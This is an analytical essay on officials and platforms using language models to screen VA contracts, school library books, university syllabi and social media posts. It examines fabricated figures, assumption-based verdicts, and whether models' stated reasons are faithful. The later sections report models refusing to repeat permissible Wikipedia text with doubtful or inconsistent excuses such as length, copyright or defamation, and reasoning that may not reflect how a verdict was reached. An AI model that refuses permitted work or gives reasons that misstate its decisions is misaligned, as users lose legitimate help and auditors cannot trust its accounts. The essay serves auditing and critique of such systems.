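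A value with no source in the text would strictly be an invention. ProPublica does not say how many of the errors had each cause, or which cause explains the $34 million figure. It is unlikely that 1,100 separate misreadings would produce the same figure. The contracts might have shared a passage that contained it, such as the spending limit of a common umbrella contract, or the model might have supplied it without a source. An auditor could find out by searching the first 10,000 characters of each contract for the number.

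An outdated document should be replaced with a current one, and an answer based on a misread page should be checked against the passage. To prevent invented numbers, the script could require the model to quote the line each number came from. None of this was necessary for contract values, because the US government publishes them in a database called USAspending. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that the team was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

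The wrong values probably did not change the verdicts, since the verdict pass apparently never received them. They could still have misled the people who read the list, because a supposed saving of $34 million makes a contract look like a priority for cancellation.

### A verdict without any information

For one contract, the extraction pass returned "Not found" in every field, but the verdict pass still labelled it munchable. The stated reasons were that the model had no evidence that the contract involved "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

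The contract was to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. It described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" and said they must be maintained and inspected. On a natural reading of Lavingia's own rules, the contract was protected as maintenance of critical medical equipment.

ProPublica does not explain why the model found nothing. The sentence about safety may have come after the first 10,000 characters. But a contract's number and vendor normally appear on the first page, so the model may have received little or no readable text, which can happen when a PDF contains scanned images.

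The model treated a lack of evidence for keeping the contract as evidence for cancelling it. That inference is sometimes reasonable. How strong it is depends on how often a contract that does support patient care would fail to mention it in the text provided:

odds after reading = odds before × P(no mention | not patient care) ÷ P(no mention | patient care)

Here "odds" means the odds that the contract does *not* support patient care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contracts unrelated to care never mention it, and that 90% of those that support care mention it somewhere in the full document. Finding no mention in the full document then multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. If only 20% mention it in the opening pages, finding no mention there multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the model receives no readable text, it will find no mention of care whatever the contract is for,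 so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds do not change.

The published extracts contain no instruction to the model to cancel every contract that nobody has shown to be necessary. An agency that wants to cut spending could adopt that rule, and someone could defend the verdict on those grounds. VA staff had already faced something like it before Lavingia arrived, when an internal email told them to justify a threatened contract in no more than 255 characters, or about forty words. Even under that rule, the accurate reason would have been "nobody has shown that VA needs this contract", which would have given someone a reason to check. The model instead assumed that the work was administrative.

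The justification at least disclosed an assumption. Someone who saw the word "assuming" might have opened the contract, but the label alone gave no such warning. Experiments are needed to explain why models answer at all in these conditions, but in this case a simple check in the code could have sent any contract with ten missing fields to a human reader.

### Revisions in one direction

Lavingia's prompt listed three rules under the heading "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors", and each made more contracts munchable. The rules covered contracts for managing the life cycle of drugs, for backup administrative roles, and for extending renovation work that was not "directly tied to patient care".

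The list of clarifications began at number 2. Lavingia told ProPublica that someone at DOGE had most likely complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough, and that he supposed he had left out one of the proposed rules because he disagreed with it. ProPublica found no clarification that corrected the opposite error of flagging a contract that VA needed.

To see the effect of such revisions, suppose that VA has 1,000 contracts and needs 900 of them.

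| | Unneeded contracts flagged | Needed contracts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 60 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 60% |
| After revision | 80 of 100 | 120 of 900 | 40% |

A reviewer who looks only for missed savings sees the misses fall from 40 to 20 and concludes that the prompt has improved, even though the number of needed contracts marked for cancellation has tripled. If the next review also looks only at misses, it will move the prompt further in the same direction, and nothing will correct it. A fairer test would have people label a sample of contracts in advance and count both kinds of error after every change.

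Some revisions to the published prompt may have been meant to make it flag fewer contracts. Its 17 exemptions for audits and inspections are so specific that they could be corrections to earlier versions that flagged too many, though ProPublica does not report when or why Lavingia added them.

There is also a reasonable argument for flagging too many contracts. If people carefully review the contracts a screening tool flags, they will remove the false alarms, but they may never look at a contract the tool missed. Whether this argument applies to VA depends on how careful its review was.

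### The author's reply

Lavingia did not defend the script's accuracy. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it, and his government laptop would not let him install ordinary programming software. He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong contract values.

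These constraints explain some of the faults better than others. The older model may well explain the 10,000-character limit, since OpenAI had models that could take more than fifty times as much text. But with a newer model, the meaning of "multiple layers removed" would still have been unclear, and a contract's opening pages would still not have shown whether VA had employees to take over the work. One more line in the prompt would have let the model answer "cannot tell."

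Lavingia's main defence was that the script made no decisions. He put the munchable contracts at the top of a list, gave it to VA employees, and said that VA terminated no contract "without human review". VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". In a later statement reported by ProPublica, he described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by VA employees, including the career experts responsible for each contract.

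### What is known about the human review

By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, and another was for analyzing blood samples. VA was also cutting contracts from other lists, so the overlap does not show that the script caused these cancellations. Reviewers had not necessarily saved the other flagged contracts, since ProPublica could not tell how many more VA planned to cancel.

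The best-documented reviews took place before the script existed. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an investigation by VA's inspector general. On 21 February 2025, VA officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives told them to terminate the contracts, although some reviews were unfinished.

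As those reviews continued, the number of contracts proposed for termination fell, and on 3 March VA announced that it would cancel 585 instead of more than 870. VA employees could therefore stop some cancellations, at least in that round. This gives some support to Kasperowicz's account, but it does not show how employees treated Lavingia's list or whether they saw the model's reasons as well as its labels.

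In a letter of 13 June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to examine what instructions Lavingia had received, who had approved his code, and how much career experts had been involved (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). They also asked for the purpose of every contract that he had identified and VA had then terminated.

The inspector general reported in September 2026 that VA had set up procedures for reviewing contracts and that its contracting officials had generally followed federal rules. That counts in VA's favour, but the rules let the government end a contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, so officials can follow them and still cancel something a hospital needs. Military Times reports no finding about the script.

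The investigation also raises doubts about Lavingia's assurance that staff had corrected the values. In May 2025, VA told Congress that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. VA listed 16 of them at $1 billion or more, but none was worth more than $150 million, and one listed at over $21 billion was worth about $74 million. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not understand contracting terms, so the script did not necessarily cause these errors, but they show that wildly wrong values could pass VA's checks and reach Congress.

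VA was also unsure which contracts it had cancelled. A second list, in July 2025, covered 1,664 contract actions that VA said it had terminated or was terminating. The inspector general found that VA had terminated only 366 of them and had later reinstated 17 of those 366. An outsider could not have relied on either list to learn what became of the contracts marked "munchable".

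## School books and university courses screened by a chatbot

In 2023 a school district in Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT whether books described a "sex act". The district gave it only the titles, whereas Lavingia's script gave its model at least the opening pages of each contract. In 2025 officials at the Texas A&M University System used an AI tool to search course documents, but the number of courses it found changed with the wording of the question.

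### Nineteen books in Mason City

In May 2023 Iowa passed a law requiring school library books to be "age-appropriate", which rules out any "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The law took effect on 1 July, and from January 2024 employees who knowingly broke it could face disciplinary action.

Bridgette Exman, the district's assistant superintendent, told Fox News that staff compiled lists of books often challenged elsewhere, set aside those challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and checked which of the rest were in the district's libraries. That left "just over 40" books, though Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, puts the number at almost 50. For each book, staff asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description of a sex act?" Some reports give the wording as "description or depiction".

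ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books, and the district took them off the shelves. The books included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, an account of a Texas high school football team.

The district's criterion was much clearer than "relate at all to DEI". Exman said in Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) that age-appropriateness was "pretty subjective" but that the filter for sex acts was "more objective". Iowa's legal code defines "sex act", but the district's question did not include that definition. "Description" is still vague. A novel may mention a rape in half a sentence or end a scene at the bedroom door, and the question did not specify whether either is enough.

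### Answers from a title

*19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023) quotes the district's statement that "[e]ach of these texts was reviewed using AI software." But officials had used ChatGPT on the titles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* (2023). Anything ChatGPT wrote about a book's contents therefore came from its training or was invented.

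That training may have included some of the novels, but it probably also included reviews, plot summaries and news stories about parents who wanted the books removed. Every book on the district's list had drawn complaints about sexual content. ChatGPT could have answered "yes" because it had learned about those complaints, without any information about a particular passage, but nobody has reported testing this.

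Giving a model only a title also makes its answer harder to audit. A reader can check a rationale for a grant against the description the model received, but a title contains nothing to check against, so the auditor has to get the book. If ChatGPT names a scene, a librarian can look for it, and finding one such passage is enough to confirm a "yes". Showing that a "yes" is wrong requires reading the whole book.

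The auditor also cannot delete the cited passage and run the question again, because the passage was never in the input. The auditor can instead ask about invented titles, since a model that answers "yes" about a book that doesn't exist must be guessing, or require an exact quotation and search the book for it. The published accounts do not include the explanations ChatGPT gave with its 19 "yes" answers, so readers cannot tell whether it invented any scenes.

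### What reporters got when they asked again

Popular Science asked ChatGPT about the same 19 books and got a very different result. ChatGPT put only four under "Explicit or Sexual Content". It described another six as having mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and the other nine as having little or no explicit sexual content.

The drop from 19 to four may partly reflect a difference in wording. The reporters had asked, "Do any of the following books or book series contain explicit or sexual scenes?" A book can describe a sex act without being explicit, so some of the different answers could both be right. Exman made a similar point to Fox News, saying that she had used the language of the law and that people who asked about "explicit content" had received different responses.

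Popular Science also got apparently contradictory answers about Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*. ChatGPT first said the novel had little or no explicit sexual content, then that it "does contain a description of a sexual assault". These statements are compatible if the description is brief, but only the second addresses the Iowa law's criterion.

ChatGPT's different answers about *Friday Night Lights* are harder to explain. When the Philadelphia Inquirer's reporter asked whether the book would "depict or describe a sexual act", ChatGPT said "No", adding that the book was mainly about high school football and "does not include explicit sexual content". In the district's screenshots, it had answered "yes" to what the newspaper calls the same prompt. The reason ChatGPT gave the reporter is narrower than the question, which did not ask whether the content was explicit.

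The answer may have changed by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question, or because OpenAI had updated ChatGPT. It may also have depended on which title was entered. The reporter typed the book's full title, with its subtitle, while the short title also belongs to a film and a television series. If the district used the short title, ChatGPT might have drawn on information about the series.

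### The district's defence

Exman said that it was "simply not feasible" to read every book, and that the state had given no guidance. She wanted a "defensible process" that would show good faith with "minimal time and energy". She already knew some of the books from teaching English, and the district's teacher librarian found none of the 19 surprising. She told Fox News that ChatGPT would not have "the final say", but that using it meant she would read "five or six books instead of thousands".

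Most of that saving came from the lists of challenged books and the library catalogue, which had reduced thousands of books to about 40 before ChatGPT reduced those to 19. Staff then looked for specific passages that broke the law. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse 'Friday Night Lights' ban after backlash* (2023) reports that they could use sources such as BookLooks, a website where parents review books, for 13 of the 19. They read the other six in whole or in part. The district could have looked up all 40 in the same way without ChatGPT, though staff would have had to read somewhat more.

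After these checks, the district decided to return *Friday Night Lights*, *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* and *Killing Mr. Griffin* to its libraries. The other 16 stayed off the shelves, so the district upheld about 84% of ChatGPT's "yes" answers. That figure is weak evidence of ChatGPT's ability, because the district had chosen books that people had already challenged over sexual content. Someone who answered "yes" every time might have done nearly as well. Exman also did not describe any check of the 20 or more books that ChatGPT had cleared.

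Exman later argued in a New York Times essay, quoted in The Verge's *About that school district that banned books using ChatGPT*, that "we used A.I. to try to keep books". This defence is reasonable if the alternative was to remove every challenged book, but it depends on ChatGPT having been right about the books it cleared. The district could also have kept the books on the shelves while staff read them, since it knew, as Pendharkar notes, that penalties would not begin until January.

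Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed its own policy, under which a committee considers objections to a book. Superintendent Pat Hamilton replied that keeping a book with a sex act in it would risk breaking the law whatever the committee decided. He was right that a committee could not have kept a book on its merits, but its members could have checked whether the book contained a sex act.

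### How many courses discuss feminism?

In September 2025 the Texas A&M University System promised to audit courses at all 12 of its universities after an outcry over a lesson on gender identity. Staff used a tool built on OpenAI's services to search syllabi and course descriptions. The Texas Tribune (2025) obtained emails about early tests of the tool.

On 25 September Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. Each time she worded the question slightly differently, she got a different number. The Tribune does not give the numbers, so it is unclear how much they differed.

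Castillo suggested to colleagues that the tool was learning from her earlier queries, or that "we need to fine tune our requests to get the best results". She may also have asked several different questions. A careful person who counted courses that "mention", "discuss" or "focus on" feminism would get different totals too, because a course on Victorian novels might mention feminism in one week without being about it.

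Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Tribune that such systems only predict the next word and that their answers are not based on "looking at information". That seems too strong for a tool that searches course documents, but small changes in a prompt can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. Staff could have tested whether wording was the main cause of the different counts by asking one question ten times in new conversations, then doing the same with another wording. If the counts varied as much within each wording as between the two, wording would not be the main cause.

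Nobody can tell which wording gives "the best results" unless people have read and classified a sample of syllabi. Without that check, an official who tries several wordings could keep the one that gives the number she expected. There is no evidence that Castillo did this. Two wordings could also produce the same total but disagree about which courses to include, for example if each finds 30 courses but not the same 30. To check the result, an auditor needs the name of each course and the passage that led the tool to include it.

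Mark Schultz, the system's deputy chief information officer, replied to Castillo that the tool had "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not eliminate. When the Tribune asked whether the problem had been solved, system spokesman Chris Bryan said staff were still testing the "accuracy, relevance and repeatability of the prompts". He added that people, not software, would make any decisions about courses.

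Human decisions would be a safeguard if reviewers read the syllabi, including some that the tool did not flag. T. Philip Nichols, an education researcher at Baylor University, doubted that even reading the syllabus would be enough, because it may not show how a teacher handles a topic.

An outsider would struggle to check any of this. The system planned for about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester. Castillo wrote that she would share search terms in person or by phone instead of by email, and the system did not give the Tribune a list of them. Yet James Hallmark, the system's vice chancellor for academic affairs, had promised the board "consistent, evidence-based criteria".

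In January 2026 Hallmark said the system had used AI to screen courses under its new policy on race and gender ideology, according to WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President* (2026). Texas Standard's *Political oversight reaches Texas college classrooms* (2026) reports that Texas A&M modified hundreds of syllabi at its main campus. It is unclear how many of those changes, if any, were prompted by the tool's results.

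### Prompts that assume an answer

Texas State University, part of a different system, flagged 280 courses for review and gave its faculty a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant. The prompt contained instructions to "identify any language that signals advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments" and then to write three alternative versions without that language. The assistant could in principle have found nothing wrong, but the request for three rewrites implied that there was something to remove. The university would not explain how it chose the courses, and there is no evidence that AI flagged them.

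A prompt can also lead a model in the opposite direction. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, a post for the American Library Association, asked ChatGPT to summarise the "educational merits" of books that the Texas lieutenant governor wanted schools to remove. The prompt assumed that the books had merits, and ChatGPT supplied some, which Stroshane presents as a rebuttal of the case for removal. The exercise supports his argument that the wording of a prompt shapes the response, but is weak evidence that the books have merit.

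### AI-written reasons at a Salford school

A case in England left a fuller record of the reasons. In November 2025 the Lowry Academy, a secondary school in Salford, began removing books from its library after the headteacher objected to Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a study of misogynist networks. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) reproduces the school's list of 193 entries. The school admitted in a document that "the categorisation was generated using AI" but called it "broadly accurate".

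The librarian said the school told her to remove books that were not written for children, had potentially upsetting themes, or could be a safeguarding risk or "inappropriate", a term nobody defined.

The list's reason for Nicholas Sparks's *The Notebook* was "romantic drama about enduring love and memory loss". This summarizes the novel accurately but doesn't explain why a teenager should not read it, so it is an unsupported match. The reason for *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race* was "race, discrimination", which only names the book's subject.

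Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music* was on the list because it "may include sexual material, violence, abuse, substance misuse, or psychologically distressing themes". The School Libraries Group, a professional body that supported the librarian, said none of this was true. The words "may include" make the claim hard to disprove, and it could apply to almost any novel for adults. A model given only the title could have written the warning, though Index on Censorship does not report what the school gave the model.

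Elliott points out in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves* that it is not known whether AI also chose the books. According to one school report, "several books have been removed based on assumptions about potential themes" or because the school's safeguarding lead had classed them as adult texts. This suggests that a person chose at least some of them, and that the AI may have supplied its reasons only afterwards.

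The school disputes the librarian's account. It told The Mill's *Revealed* that it had not "banned" books, and that after an audit it had sorted them into age-appropriate categories and returned all but "a very small number" to the shelves. Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026) quotes a school email that attached a list of books the safeguarding lead "has removed from the library". Both accounts could be true if the school removed the books and later returned most of them.

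The librarian resigned while facing disciplinary action. In January 2026 the local authority upheld a safeguarding complaint against her, finding that she had caused no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. According to Index on Censorship, the hearing focused on a few titles, so it did not test most of the reasons on the list.

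## Content moderation with the written policy as the prompt

DOGE officials and the Mason City school district asked ChatGPT one short question about each grant or book. Social media platforms have much longer criteria. Bluesky's moderation policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's has more than 26,000, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). A platform can now give its policy to a language model as instructions and ask whether a post breaks the rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method differs from older automated moderation.

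### From labelled posts to written instructions

Platforms have usually automated moderation by training a classifier. Policy staff write guidelines, and human annotators use them to label a large set of posts. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical weights so that its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. The classifier then scores each post, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold. Bluesky, for example, applies its self-harm label when Hive, a commercial image classifier, returns a self-harm score of at least 0.96.

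Such a classifier learns the policy only from the annotators' decisions, not from the written policy itself. It returns a category and a score but no explanation.

In policy-as-prompt moderation, the model receives the policy and the post together and writes a verdict. Staff can change the policy by editing the prompt, whereas they might have to retrain a classifier on new labels. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old posts is often impractical. The prompt also gives auditors a written record of the criterion, which they could not get from a classifier's weights.

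However, if one annotator misunderstands a rule when labelling a large set of posts, thousands of labels from other people dilute the mistake, whereas a badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every post to which it applies. Models also respond to features of a text that a human moderator would ignore, such as punctuation, capital letters, or whether the rules appear as bullet points or paragraphs. Staff still have to compare the model's decisions with human ones to check that it is applying the policy as intended, so they need labelled posts for testing even if they no longer need them for training.

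Palla and colleagues at Spotify add that platforms may struggle to track changes to their prompts, so an auditor may not be able to recover the wording the model was given when it judged a post.

The model may receive instructions besides the platform's policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt stacks", in which instructions from the company that developed the model take priority over those of the platform using it. An auditor who has only the platform's prompt could therefore miss rules that affected the verdict. Some moderators may also want to keep their prompts secret, because users who know the exact wording could find ways around it.

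Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, partly because users need to be able to contest decisions and a model cannot take responsibility for them. Their paper is an argument about governance and does not measure how well the method works.

### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues did measure it, using Bluesky because its posts and moderation labels are public. They assembled four sets of 1,000 posts:

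- a random sample
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities

Two of the researchers judged each post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the labelled posts, 35% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

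The researchers then compared two ways of instructing a model. In the instruction-driven version, the fullest prompt contained a description of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules about what each label covers, 177 rules in total. In the example-driven version, the prompt replaced the guidelines and detailed rules with posts that Bluesky had already labelled, ten for each label, and ten safe posts. The researchers didn't train a classifier for either version.

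Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet, use Hive's documentation to draft some of the policy points in these prompts. A model that quoted one of these points word for word would be quoting a rule that Bluesky had not written.

The table shows results for the random sample. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged. The examples are the posts most typical of each label, because choosing them this way worked best for most models.

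| Model | Precision, full policy | Recall, full policy | Precision, examples | Recall, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 53% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 31% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 58% | 27% | 88% |

Bluesky's own service had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R). Gemini's F1 score with the full policy was 0.60 and that of Bluesky's service was 0.22, which the paper presents as nearly triple the performance.

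These percentages depend on very few posts. The recall figures are consistent with about 24 violations in the random sample, so each catch or miss changed a model's recall by about four percentage points. The percentages imply that Gemini caught about 16 violations and wrongly flagged about 13 safe posts, while Bluesky's service caught three and wrongly flagged none. Gemini's false alarms matter less if people review every flag than if a flag automatically removes the post. Bluesky's perfect precision is partly luck, since only 83% of its labels were right in the larger set of labelled posts.

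Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The short description of "rude", for example, covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", which could apply to many posts. The detailed rules exempt crude language aimed at a situation or an object instead of a person. "Constructive purpose" is still vague, but the exemption settles many of the cases the short description leaves open.

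Examples were less reliable. Models wrongly flagged 29% of safe posts when the examples were the labelled posts most similar to the one under review, compared with 14% when they were typical examples. "Rude" accounted for many of these mistakes. The researchers suggest that the models were matching superficial words and images. Examples also cost 32 times as much as the full policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly without better results.

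The study does not include a classifier trained on Bluesky's labelled posts, so it cannot show whether policy-as-prompt moderation would beat one. The closest comparison is with Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe chatbot conversations under a fixed set of categories. It scored 0.14 on the random posts, and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, scored 0.44. Training a model on one policy can apparently make it hard to redirect to another, but a classifier trained for Bluesky would not need redirecting.

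The human labels have limits too. The annotators were researchers, not professional moderators, and they judged each post without the conversation around it. A reply that seems rude on its own may be a joke between friends.

### Policy quotations after the verdict

The researchers also asked the models to justify their verdicts on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. After each verdict, they sent a further message asking for a two- or three-sentence explanation with exact quotations from the policy, and told the model not to describe "alternatives you considered". An auditor reading the explanation would therefore have no sign that another label was nearly as good.

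Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label, but when they disagreed, both could quote the policy in support. One post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting or inciting violence. Qwen labelled it safe, described it as a general political opinion, and quoted a rule that allows "vigorous debate" and harsh commentary on ideas.

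Qwen's quotation is less convincing in context. In the published prompt, the sentence about vigorous debate appears in the notes on intolerance, and a second sentence that Qwen quoted, about harsh criticism, appears in the notes on rudeness. The notes on threats contain a more relevant exemption, for exaggeration and dark humour. A program that searched the policy for Qwen's words would find text very close to them, but would not detect that it came from the rules for other labels.

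As printed in the paper, one of Qwen's quotations shortens the policy's "substantive criticism, disagreement, or debate" to "substantive criticism". Either the researchers or the model may have abridged it. The researchers do not report checking the quotations against the policy, which a computer could do automatically.

Other disagreements came from ambiguity in the rules. In one post, a user who wanted to get rid of a government wrote "Kill it with fire!" Qwen labelled this as incitement to violence against a group. Gemma labelled it safe because it was aimed at a government entity rather than individuals. The rule protects "individuals or groups", so the verdict depends partly on whether a government is a group. Neither explanation included this question, so the case is an example of ambiguity collapse.

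Two of the researchers then compared the models' answers where the models disagreed. They judged separately which verdict was better and which model used the policy better to support its own verdict. Their agreement was only fair on both questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.27 for verdicts and 0.25 for policy support, compared with 0.81 when the annotators labelled the full set of posts.

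When one model labelled a post "rude" and the other labelled it "safe", the two researchers agreed 60% of the time on which answer was better supported, but only 40% of the time on which verdict was better. A reader can therefore think a model's justification is the best available for its verdict and still be unsure that the verdict is right.

Gemma and Qwen each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When the two models agreed on a label, the rules they cited most often were similar (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models interpreted the same policy differently.

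That may be true, but a model that has to support the label "rude" will naturally quote the definition of "rude", whether or not that rule affected its verdict. The researchers compared prompts with more and less policy text, but they removed whole sections at a time and did not match the removals to the rules the models cited.

### Reasons for refusing to repeat Wikipedia

Auditors have less information when the policy is not in the prompt. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, studied what language models refuse to write. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues such as abortion, religion and policing, and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each. They ran the requests about every two weeks in summer 2025.

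Any restriction here came from the models' training or the companies' filters. The researchers gave the models no rules to apply, and the models were not moderating users' posts. Refusals were rare, from 1.2% of requests for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the reasons given for them were often doubtful.

GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. For example, it declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because of its "extraordinary length and complexity". Dai and colleagues found more than 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 had repeated a longer page, though the stated reason sounds plausible because the Uyghur page was longer than 97% of the others.

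They also tried cutting refused pages to 19,000 characters, about the median length. GPT-4.1 repeated some of the shortened pages, which suggests that length may have mattered in those cases, although the cut could also have removed a sensitive passage. It refused others again and still cited their length. A cleaner test would add harmless text to short pages that the model had repeated and check whether it then refused them.

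Other reasons were hard to reconcile with the source. Both GPT models sometimes cited copyright, but Wikipedia's licence allows people to copy its text if they credit it. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Tech bro" on the grounds that it contained recent claims the model could not verify, yet it repeated many other pages about events after its training ended. It also refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual misconduct, because the allegations "could be defamatory".

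A model may apply a reason inconsistently without having invented it. "Too risky to repeat" is a vague standard, and the psychology students who sorted borderline items also changed their minds from one month to the next. Dai and colleagues found similar instability when they ran some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", but it refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 runs. Whether it refused that last page depended partly on chance, so no reason about the page's content could fully explain why one run ended in a refusal and another did not.

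Dai and colleagues treat these reasons as wording that models learned in training to use when they refuse, and do not assume that any of them describe how the models reached their decisions. That seems the right default, because an outsider without the actual policy cannot check whether "content policy" names a real rule. The outsider can only compare the reason with other pages that the model did repeat.

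### OpenAI's reasoning channel

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model designed for policy-as-prompt moderation. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download and run both. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning before classifying the content.

OpenAI presents this reasoning as a way to explain decisions. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers that they can review it "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the separate reasoning channel critical for staff who need to "understand and audit why a decision or classification was made". The model's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists "increased trust in policy decisions" among the benefits.

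Staff might see from the reasoning that the model overlooked an exemption, misread a sarcastic post or relied on a detail that isn't in the post. The reasoning also comes before the classification, so it could have influenced the result, unlike the policy quotations in the Bluesky study.

But the reasoning a model writes before its verdict may not have produced that verdict, so developers still have to test whether changing the input changes the result. Gpt-oss-safeguard suits such tests because developers can keep their own copy and rerun the same version with the same settings.

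The people whose posts the model judges may never see this reasoning. OpenAI describes the raw text as meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using the models to classify content, not as chatbots that users talk to directly. A platform that must give its users a statement of reasons, as platforms in the European Union must, would therefore have to produce a separate explanation. An auditor would need both texts because the explanation could differ from the reasoning, for example by citing a broad rule where the model had applied a narrow one.

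### When most flags are wrong

A model can be right about nearly every post and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts and 1% of them violate its policy. The model catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not violate | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
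| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The model gives the right verdict on 9,500 posts, or 95%. But only 95 of its 590 flags are right, a precision of 16%. The cause is the small number of violations. If v is the share of posts that violate the policy, r is the model's recall and f is the share of safe posts that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = v × r ÷ (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

If half the posts violated the policy, the same model's precision would be 95%. This helps explain why Gemini's precision in the Bluesky study was 55% on random posts but 88% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which broke the rules. On a platform where 1% of posts are violations, Gemini's rates from the random sample would give a precision of about one third.

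The model can write a fluent reason for each of the 590 flags, including the 495 wrong ones, and many of the reasons for the wrong flags may be true of the post. For instance, the Bluesky annotators considered a post containing the phrase "Performative horseshit" safe, but Gemma labelled it a violation when given examples instead of the full policy. "This post contains crude language" would be an accurate reason for calling it rude, but the policy allows crude language that does not attack a person or a group.

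A reason helps a reviewer only if wrong flags tend to have worse reasons than right ones. If the reasons are equally convincing, a reviewer who reads all 590 still has about a 16% chance of being right when she upholds a flag. Suppose, as an invented example, that she rejects the reasons for 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. She is left with about 86 right flags and 99 wrong ones, so precision rises to 46%. More than half of the flags she upholds are still wrong, so she would do better to read the posts and the rules as well.

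The same problem affects searches for misuse in very large collections. For *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) from OpenAI's GPT Store over eight months. They identified 2,051 that fell under at least one of ten forbidden scenarios, about 0.27% of the total.

Shen and colleagues identified the 2,051 misused GPTs by combining a language model's scores with human review, so the precision of the scores alone would have to be calculated from the list as it stood before people checked it. If those 2,051 were the only misused GPTs in the store, and a model screened the whole collection with the error rates from the example above, it would correctly flag about 1,950 and wrongly flag about 37,700, a precision of 5%. Without human review, the people who built those 37,700 GPTs could all be given plausible explanations of violations they had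 not committed.

### Missing reasons and wrongful bans

Some moderation systems give no reason. DeepSeek often refused the Wikipedia pages with only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Social media users may similarly learn that they lost an account for breaking "community standards", but not which post or rule was responsible.

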